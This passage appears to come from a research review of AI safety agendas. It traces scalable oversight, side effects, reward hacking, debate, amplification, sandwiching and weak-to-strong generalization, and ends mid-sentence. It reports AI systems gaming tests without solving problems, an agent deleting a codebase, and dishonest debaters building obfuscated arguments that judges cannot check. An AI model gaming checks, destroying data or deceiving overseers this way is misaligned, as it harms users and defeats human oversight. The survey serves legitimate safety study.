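The Singapore report gives scalable oversight one paragraph, in a section on controlling very capable systems. It warns that these techniques are not uniquely useful for safety, since a developer could also use them to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor. However, a version of the problem appears more prominently in one of the seven policy areas at the front of the report, which covers loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development. One of the priorities there is to check that AI systems that supervise other AI systems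 are themselves trustworthy.

Of the six lists from 2016 to 2021, only the 2016 agenda itself has a heading for scalable oversight, but all five from 2023 onwards have one. On this evidence, the name largely dropped out of general lists during the change from game-playing agents to language models and came back once language models were established.

### Side effects and safe exploration

Side effects had a stronger position than scalable oversight in the early years. A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but can't list everything else in the room that it should leave intact. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment.

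The crudest version penalizes any difference between the room now and the room at the start. A robot with that penalty would also try to stop other people from changing anything. It seems better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive, but "passive" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going.

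Another proposal was to penalize the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions could control what happens next. Amodei and colleagues showed that this measure can be badly wrong. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot has just two choices, to press it or not. The penalty might even lead a robot to break a vase now so that it no longer has the option to break it later.

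Leike and colleagues found a further difficulty with using inaction as the standard. Doing nothing sometimes leads to a bad result that the agent is meant to prevent. An agent that tries to stay close to that result may avoid its task, or complete the task and then return things to how they would have been if it had done nothing.

In their game for this problem, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and a box blocks the direct route. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer path that pushes it sideways and leaves it movable. A hidden score subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in the corner. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on their games. Both did quite well on the visible points and poorly on the hidden scores, as one would expect, since the visible points included no penalty for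 trapping the box.

In 2018 Everitt and colleagues still called how to measure impact a major open question. Neither of the later lists in the table has a heading for this problem, so it seems to have dropped out without being solved. Perhaps it came to look less urgent because language models learn from their training text that people dislike side effects such as broken vases. But learning this doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid causing them.

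AI agents have brought the problem of side effects back, mostly under other names. The Singapore contributors describe an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, which in the vocabulary of 2016 is a very large side effect. They discuss it under limits on autonomy and recommend sandboxing, which means restricting the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Sandboxing is more practical than a general measure of impact, but it protects only what the agent can be kept away from, so an agent that has to edit code to do its job can still wreck that code.

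Researchers have also gone back to the 2017 games with language-model agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them, including the box puzzle. In that puzzle, the direct route scores 45 visible points and the detour 43, but a hidden penalty reduces the direct route's score to 35. The agents get a description of the grid and its rules that doesn't mention safety, and they have to learn from experience what makes an action dangerous. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also includes the box puzzle, along with the absent supervisor and a game with an off-switch. Judging by that paper's title, side effects have become one example of reward hacking.

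Safe exploration has had less of a revival. It concerns harm done while a system is still learning, such as when a cleaning robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In the 2017 game, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island. It can always see how far it is from the water, and it must stay dry both during and after training.

Catastrophic mistakes during training were a serious concern for agents that learned everything by trial and error. Everitt and colleagues cite an estimate that a standard game-playing agent makes around a million of them, such as jumping off a cliff. One remedy was a second neural network, trained on human examples, that blocked actions it classified as too dangerous. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

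A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about electrical outlets before it takes its first action, and its developers can let it practise in simulated environments where mistakes do little harm. That is probably why safe exploration has no heading on the Singapore list, even though agents are one of that list's main subjects. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* leaves out the island game, and its agents learn what is dangerous partly by doing it. This is harmless in a grid game. If companies start training agents by trial and error on live systems, they will be doing what researchers on safe exploration wanted to prevent, and the problem may well return.

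### Robustness, reward hacking and the other rivals

Robustness has kept its name better than scalable oversight has, partly because the name is so broad. Russell and colleagues used "robust" for the whole computer-science part of their near-term agenda, including mathematical proofs about software and human control of vehicles. The 2016 robustness problem covered only unfamiliar settings, such as a factory floor for a robot trained in an office. Leike and colleagues treated unfamiliar settings and hostile ones as separate problems. They tested the first by moving a bridge over lava by one square after training, and the second by having the agent guess which box held a reward that a friend or an enemy had hidden.

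By 2026, "robustness" often meant resistance to deliberate attacks. The Singapore contributors have a subsection called "Adversarial Robustness", and cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. They also mention unfamiliar situations, in their discussion of testing. But stopping people from tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for a crime is quite different from making a robot behave safely in an unfamiliar factory.

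Reward hacking has changed less. The systems in the examples have little in common, but each finds a way to score well without doing its job. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that has to collect as much dirt as possible, so it dumps out its dirt and collects it again. In one of the 2017 games, a boat should race around a track but can earn just as many points by moving back and forth over a single arrow. In another, an agent that should be watering tomatoes puts a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. The Singapore contributors cite an AI system that wrote "let's hack" and then found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems they were meant to check.

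It also appears in the table more often than scalable oversight. It has a heading in four lists, compared with two for scalable oversight, and by a loose count it appears in seven, compared with five. The only list without it is Critch and Krueger's, where only titles were counted. The Singapore contributors say that loopholes are now a leading concern for people who design evaluations.

Corrigibility is a less obvious rival, with the same counts as reward hacking. Soares and Fallenstein were working on a version of it in 2014, in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a button but have no incentive either to press the button or to keep others from pressing it. Every list in the table includes corrigibility except the 2016 agenda, which mentions shutdown in a parenthesis as an interesting problem in its own right. A comparison limited to that agenda's five problems would leave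 out one of the field's most persistent concerns.

Interpretability first got its own place on the lists in the 2018 review, though Taylor and colleagues had already discussed making models more transparent so that overseers could check decisions. It has stayed on the lists since, but at least one leading team has become less ambitious about it. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

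Deception and dangerous-capability evaluation gained headings even later. Soares and Fallenstein discussed deception as part of corrigibility, and argued that researchers should aim for systems with no incentive to deceive, rather than systems that try to deceive and fail. Dangerous-capability evaluation first appears in the table in 2026. It would have made little sense in 2016, because nobody needed to test Atari-playing systems for the ability to help someone make a weapon.

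### Is scalable oversight the most stable?

Adding the five lists from 2021 to 2025 gives thirteen in all. Scalable oversight and robustness then compare as follows:

| Lists included | Oversight, strict | Oversight, loose | Robustness, strict | Robustness, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| The 6 from 2016 to 2021 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| The 5 from 2023 to 2026 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
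| 10, without the two oldest and the grid games | 6 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Robustness leads on both counts when all the lists are included. But there are good reasons to leave out three lists: two were written before scalable oversight had a name, and Leike and colleagues chose their problems partly by what would fit on a grid. Without those three, the strict count is a tie and scalable oversight leads the loose count by one. That difference comes from Critch and Krueger's list, where a discussion of robustness inside one of the 29 directions wouldn't count. Either lead is weak evidence because it depends on which lists are included and what counts as a mention.

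Some other choices of agendas would make scalable oversight look more persistent. Critch and Krueger name five earlier agendas for comparison, including *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018) by Jan Leike and colleagues, which is largely about how to supervise agents on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Including it would add a heading for oversight in the years when it had the fewest. A fair comparison would then also need specialized agendas on robustness and interpretability.

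A stricter reading of the names would lower the counts for both oversight and robustness. Oversight would lose a heading if "amplified oversight" didn't count as the same name. If robustness had to mean coping with unfamiliar settings, as it did in 2016, it would lose Anthropic's heading and probably the Singapore one. Applying the same test to scalable oversight would mean asking how many of the later lists still refer to the 2016 problem. Even the loose count assumes that informed oversight, hierarchical learning and the gaming of human approval are all versions of one problem.

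The evidence supports counting scalable oversight among a handful of lasting problems, along with reward hacking, robustness and corrigibility. Its place on the lists has been most secure since 2023. It is not the most stable problem by name, because the term was missing from the headings of most general lists between 2017 and 2021. If stability is judged by the underlying question instead, reward hacking has a better case, because the vacuum cleaner of 2015 and the programming system of the 2020s fail in the same way. Stability of rank is harder to judge, since most of these lists don't order their problems by importance.

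## What did debate and amplification keep from the 2016 problem, and what did they change?

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three methods of scalable oversight, though few general lists of safety problems had a heading for it at the time. The methods were amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, and in all three, AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped develop the first two.

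### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) focuses on tasks that are hard to score, such as designing a city's transit system. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a passenger can tell whether a car is driving well, but one person can't take in enough of a transit design to judge it reliably. Waiting to see how the finished system performs would work, but each new piece of evidence would take about ten years.

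Amplification lets a person tackle such a question with the help of several copies of a model. Call the person H and the model X. Training repeats four steps:

1. H splits a question into parts, copies of X answer the parts, and H combines their answers into a full answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.
3. The imitator takes over H's role and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
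4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the questions, and the improved X goes back into step 1.

At first, X's answers are random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then give X the simple parts of harder questions, and X learns from H's answers to those questions.

Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and a fleet of buses. (The way of splitting the question into smaller ones follows an example from Christiano and colleagues.) X has already learned to answer narrow questions, such as how much it costs to build a tram line of a given length.

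In the first round, H gets the question "Which plan costs more over 30 years?" H asks copies of X what each plan would cost to build and to run. They answer that the tram would cost $600 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and the buses $100 million and $25 million a year. H calculates 30-year totals of $900 million for the tram and $850 million for the buses, and answers that the tram costs $50 million more. After training on many questions like this, X can compare the costs of two plans in one step. Suppose it learns to compare their usefulness and risks the same way.

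In the second round, H gets the question "Which plan is better?" and asks three copies of X about cost, usefulness and risks. One answers that the tram costs $50 million more, another that it would carry 8,000 more passengers a day, and the third that building it would close the main street for two years. H judges the extra passengers worth the money and disruption, and chooses the tram. X then learns to answer this kind of question directly too. A single answer from X now stands in for the work of a person with three assistants, each of whom once needed assistants of their own. Every further round adds another layer of assistants.

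H's last decision was a value judgement. Nothing outside the process defines a better transit system, so X has to learn what "better" means from how H weighs the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, with a short program in place of the person. In one, X was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after dozens of shuffles. The program could split a question about 40 shuffles into two questions about 20. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the program playing H answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries, depending on the task.

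If people's time could go that far on real problems, amplification would use it extremely efficiently. But the toy problems were easy to split, and Christiano and colleagues said the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. Mistakes also build up, because H usually needs several answers to be right at once. If each of three answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

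### Recursive reward modelling

The 2017 human-preferences experiment worked because people could tell good behaviour from bad in a short clip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending reward models to tasks that people can't easily evaluate. Developers would first train an assistant on a task that people can judge. The assistant would then help people evaluate a more capable agent, which would help them evaluate the next one, and so on.

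One example from Leike and colleagues is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole book to score it. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. They regard this approach as a form of amplification in which a reward model replaces imitation. Unlike the copies of X in the transit example, which help to produce an answer, the assistants help to grade one.

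The method depends on evaluation being easier than doing the task. Leike and colleagues note that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

People also have to think of everything worth checking. If no assistant looks for copying, a plagiarized novel like the one in MIRI's 2016 example could get an excellent grade. Leike and colleagues propose training another agent to criticize the list of checks and point out what is missing. They leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next agent.

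### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum, and developers can use copies of the same model for both agents so that neither is stronger.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater has picked the strongest objection. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, since Bali was still a good enough counter to Alaska.

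Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training agents to win will tend to make them honest.

One of their examples shows how a single flaw can invalidate a very long argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers up to a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all. But Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and since her two figures must add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half too. After about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

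Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which the judge is a computer program, H. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Problems this can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) accepts | P |
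| One proposal, x | ∃x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| A proposal x and a reply y | ∃x ∀y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| A long series of proposals and replies | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts | PSPACE |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it takes exponential time. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. A judge who can only check solutions may therefore be able to settle far harder questions by listening to a debate, if both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

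Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

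This was a demanding test because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. The rules made it easier by preventing either debater from lying about a pixel and requiring the liar to name a digit at the start and stick to it. Without that last requirement, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. Most successful lies passed off a digit as an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the writing, so an honest debater couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

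### What stayed the same and what changed

All three methods are designed to get more use out of scarce, trusted human judgement. In amplification, a model that imitates H saves H's time. For debate, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people would need to judge only some debates. Both models work much like the 2017 reward model.

Amplification also kept the idea of delegation from the hierarchical reinforcement learning that Amodei and colleagues had suggested. H takes the place of the top-level agent, and the copies of X are the sub-agents. The earlier worry that sub-agents might not serve the top-level goal became the worry that an assistant's mistakes might spread to the agent it helped to train.

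The overseer's position had changed, however. The office owner in the 2016 example lacked only the time to check the work. Irving and colleagues describe harder tasks, where a person may be unable to judge an answer even after hearing an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot. Michael (2024) defines scalable oversight in *Empirical Progress on Debate* as giving good feedback on work that the overseer can't do or can't check, and doesn't mention the cost of checking.

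The older problem also remained. A person can judge a novel by reading it, but that takes too long to do thousands of times. The transit system has both problems, since no one can judge the design on paper, and a city could test it by building it and waiting, but that is too slow to do repeatedly.

In the 2016 set-up, occasional true rewards during training showed where the proxy was wrong. If the overseer can't judge the work at all, there are no true rewards to compare the proxy with. Developers then have to assume that the procedure works, for example that people split questions well or that lies are hard to defend. Researchers can test these assumptions only on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, an idea that later work developed as sandwiching.

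### Obfuscated arguments

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both judges and debaters, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*. The team took short, tricky questions from a physics book. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

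The first debates were free-form text exchanges, and they didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from the weak points in their arguments. The team responded by focusing each round on a single disputed claim and basing the verdict on the last round.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. One meaning made the first half of an argument true and the other made the second half true, so the liar switched between them depending on which half was under attack. To stop this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy doesn't know which half is under attack, so a liar has to settle on one meaning or risk a contradiction. Questioning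 an earlier copy is easy to arrange with AI models, but people could only approximate it.

In their 2020 *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. The team had no fix for this problem.

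Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is far harder. A liar could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly narrowing the range. In the debate about counting primes, Bob could always find the wrong half because the theory gave him unlimited computing power, but a real debater might not be able to.

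Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics arguments worried them more. They give a recipe for making one:

- Choose a smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
- Argue that this claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
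- Do the same for the smaller claim, and keep going.

After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

A judge can't reject arguments for being long, since honest ones can be just as long. Two honest physics arguments each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and the other 999 steps look exactly like those of an honest argument.

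The experiments involved only a small group of people and a few physics problems, so we can't infer from them how often trained AI debaters would argue like this. But they undermine the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate may establish only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power, and that amplification may have the same limit.

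### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one response, a version of debate with cross-examination in which the first debater writes out every step of the work. The second debater looks for a mistake and points to it, and the judge checks only that step. Because the second debater can examine each step in turn, finding the flaw takes about as much effort as doing the work. An honest debater can therefore win without unlimited computing power, even against a liar who has it.

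The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. If a model drafts a legal contract, for example, people would need to look at the same number of sentences whether it is ten pages long or a thousand.

People don't always agree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the first debater is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. It has to give an estimate of the share of people who would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If the second debater objects, a sample of people give their opinions, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

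This version needs an extra assumption, because thousands of tiny errors in these estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The assumption is that if every estimate is off by at most ε, the probability of reaching a given conclusion changes by less than K × ε, for some fairly small K. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so a task that is very sensitive to small errors loses most of the benefit.

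Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, but their most important assumption is that the model can write out a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. The judge is then back in the position of the office owner, who could check the work but lacks the time. This makes doubly-efficient debate a better answer to the 2016 problem than to the problem debate was meant to solve.

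A model's own way of solving a problem may also be much shorter than any version people could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the human-readable version can be too long for the model to ever finish writing. The debaters could then explore only parts of it, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid obfuscation without writing out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round is about that claim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice scores points when Bob is wrong in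 the direction she named, and more points the further off he is.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same thing in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Her obfuscated argument therefore gains her very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't exploit much on average, without using vastly more computing power than she does. However, the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

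However, Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing, where ρ should be small.

They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, ρ is 100 for a proof with 100 essential steps. If exactly one step is always wrong, each step could have only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof would be certain to fail.

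Training also takes more debates when ρ is larger. In a simple recursive debate with q claims per round and d rounds, Bob might have to choose claims at random, and would then need about q^d debates to catch one flaw. With ten claims and five rounds, that is 100,000 debates. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the training signal becomes useful, or about 1,000 for five rounds if ρ is 4.

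If an argument isn't stable, the protocol tends to reject it, even if it is true. Alice still can't profit from a false argument, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version came out in July 2026. The theorem concerns average results, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate. It also assumes that the human judgements at the end are sound.

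Other theorists are trying to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single prover must convince a judge who can consult human opinion.

### Experiments with language models

In most of the early experiments on reading, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. This extra information substituted for greater ability. Irving and colleagues had recommended this kind of test in 2018, when few systems were better than people at anything worth debating.

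The first results for debate were poor. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a passage that the judge hadn't read, using short quotations as evidence. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had no help.

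*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted more carefully for what judges believed before the debate, since a judge who is right afterwards may have been right already. The table gives the judges' accuracy in these three studies.

| Study | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
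| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | No help | 48% | 76% |
| The 2026 study | GPT-5.2 | Before the debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| The 2026 study | Claude Sonnet 4 | Before the debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gains in the first three rows are large, but they may come partly from the quotations. A judge who hasn't read a story will do better after seeing the relevant lines, whoever picks them. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, adding mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for an answer chosen at random. Judges did better with debate than they did alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, where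 the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, the results of this second comparison were mixed.

This is a serious weakness, because those other tasks are closer to the problem debate was invented for. With more time, the judge could read a hidden text but might still be unable to follow a difficult proof.

The 2018 proposal also raised the possibility that judges would believe whatever they wanted to. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Debate made human judges 6.9% more accurate overall, while consultancy made them 1.3% less accurate. After a debate, language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

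The 2026 study also had fairly encouraging results for people: in five experiments with 507 participants, debate helped them correct their judgements, and less confident participants benefited more. In more than 40 experiments with language models as judges, the effects ranged from clear improvements to losses. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 in the table could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but there was no consistent gain across models. The lack of a consistent gain matters for cost because the plan was to use models in place of human judges in most debates.

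We can't learn much about obfuscated arguments from these experiments, because Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues used existing models without training them over many debates to win. That training would give a model a much stronger incentive to discover the tactics that Barnes and Christiano's debaters found.

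## How did weak-to-strong generalization restate the problem?

Researchers can test an oversight method only on tasks where they know the right answers and the overseer doesn't. If ordinary judges can already do the job well, they don't need the method. In the early 2020s, language models were still worse than people at most tasks. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes oversight techniques as often unnecessary and cumbersome for the systems of the time.

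### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help or anything they have written. At the end, the experts score the result. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

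Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model had been trained on far more medical research than any doctor could read, along with much outdated research and many uninformed social media posts. The question was whether people with no medical training could get it to give only good advice, without asking a doctor or looking anything up. They might, for example, accept only the answers that it gave consistently and supported with reasonable evidence. Doctors would then check how well this had worked.

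Keeping the experts out matters because people supervising a model that outperforms every expert will have to decide without expert help when their method is reliable enough to use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that researchers are also hoping a method that works where experts exist will work where none do.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the experiment at Anthropic, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, comes largely from practice exams for students and professionals, and many of its questions need specialist knowledge. The second, QuALITY, tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question. They could chat with a language model, which often made mistakes, and use its help however they liked.

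| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model did alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. On the exam questions, some asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation each time, which helped them notice when the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and checked them against the text.

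The two tasks happen to separate the older version of the oversight problem from the newer one. The participants could have answered the story questions given another half hour, much like the owner of the cleaning robot. On the exam questions they lacked knowledge, and more time wouldn't have helped much. The model raised the average person's score by 28 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the exams. The tasks differ in other ways too, but it makes sense that help is more useful when people can check it.

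The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. The group was therefore almost certain of about 16 wrong answers, and without an answer key they would have had no way to identify them.

Bowman and colleagues regarded the experiment as a proof of concept. They used answer keys in place of experts, and participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't have. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group who had done better alone than the model (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). The design requires participants to be worse than the model, but excluding those two may have hidden cases where the model was no help.

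### A small model in place of the person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small language model. The team, at OpenAI, wanted an experiment that resembled people supervising a superhuman system but that researchers could run quickly on almost any task. It had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label a new set of examples. This is the weak supervisor, or teacher.
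2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do the task. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 72%, and the copy trained on correct answers gets 80%. The student gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

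A high PGR doesn't mean the student is reliable. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get one question in five wrong. When the gap is small, small changes in accuracy also have a large effect on PGR. If the ceiling were 62%, a student that scored 61% would have a PGR of 0.5, despite being only one percentage point above its supervisor.

According to Burns and colleagues, a student can do better than the teacher whose labels it learns from because the student is a large pretrained model that has already learned much of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably tell to some extent whether that code does what the user asked. The labels only have to indicate which of the things it has learned people want it to report.

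The kind of mistakes the teacher makes also matters. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student can't predict them, and the correct label is still its best guess for any review. But if the teacher always takes sarcastic reviews literally, the student can learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues tested this in a simplified setting and found that students became far more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but barely more accurate when the errors were easy to predict.

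### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, turned into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred.

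| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

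Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by the smallest margin in reward modelling, the most relevant task because RLHF depends on it. The extra training on conversations raised PGR in reward modelling by only about 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques.

In chess, the PGR fell as the student grew larger relative to its teacher. Burns and colleagues therefore had the small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught an even larger one, much as each assistant in recursive reward modelling helps people evaluate the next. This worked well for chess but helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

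The confidence loss had the largest effect. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when the teacher disagrees. In simplified form:

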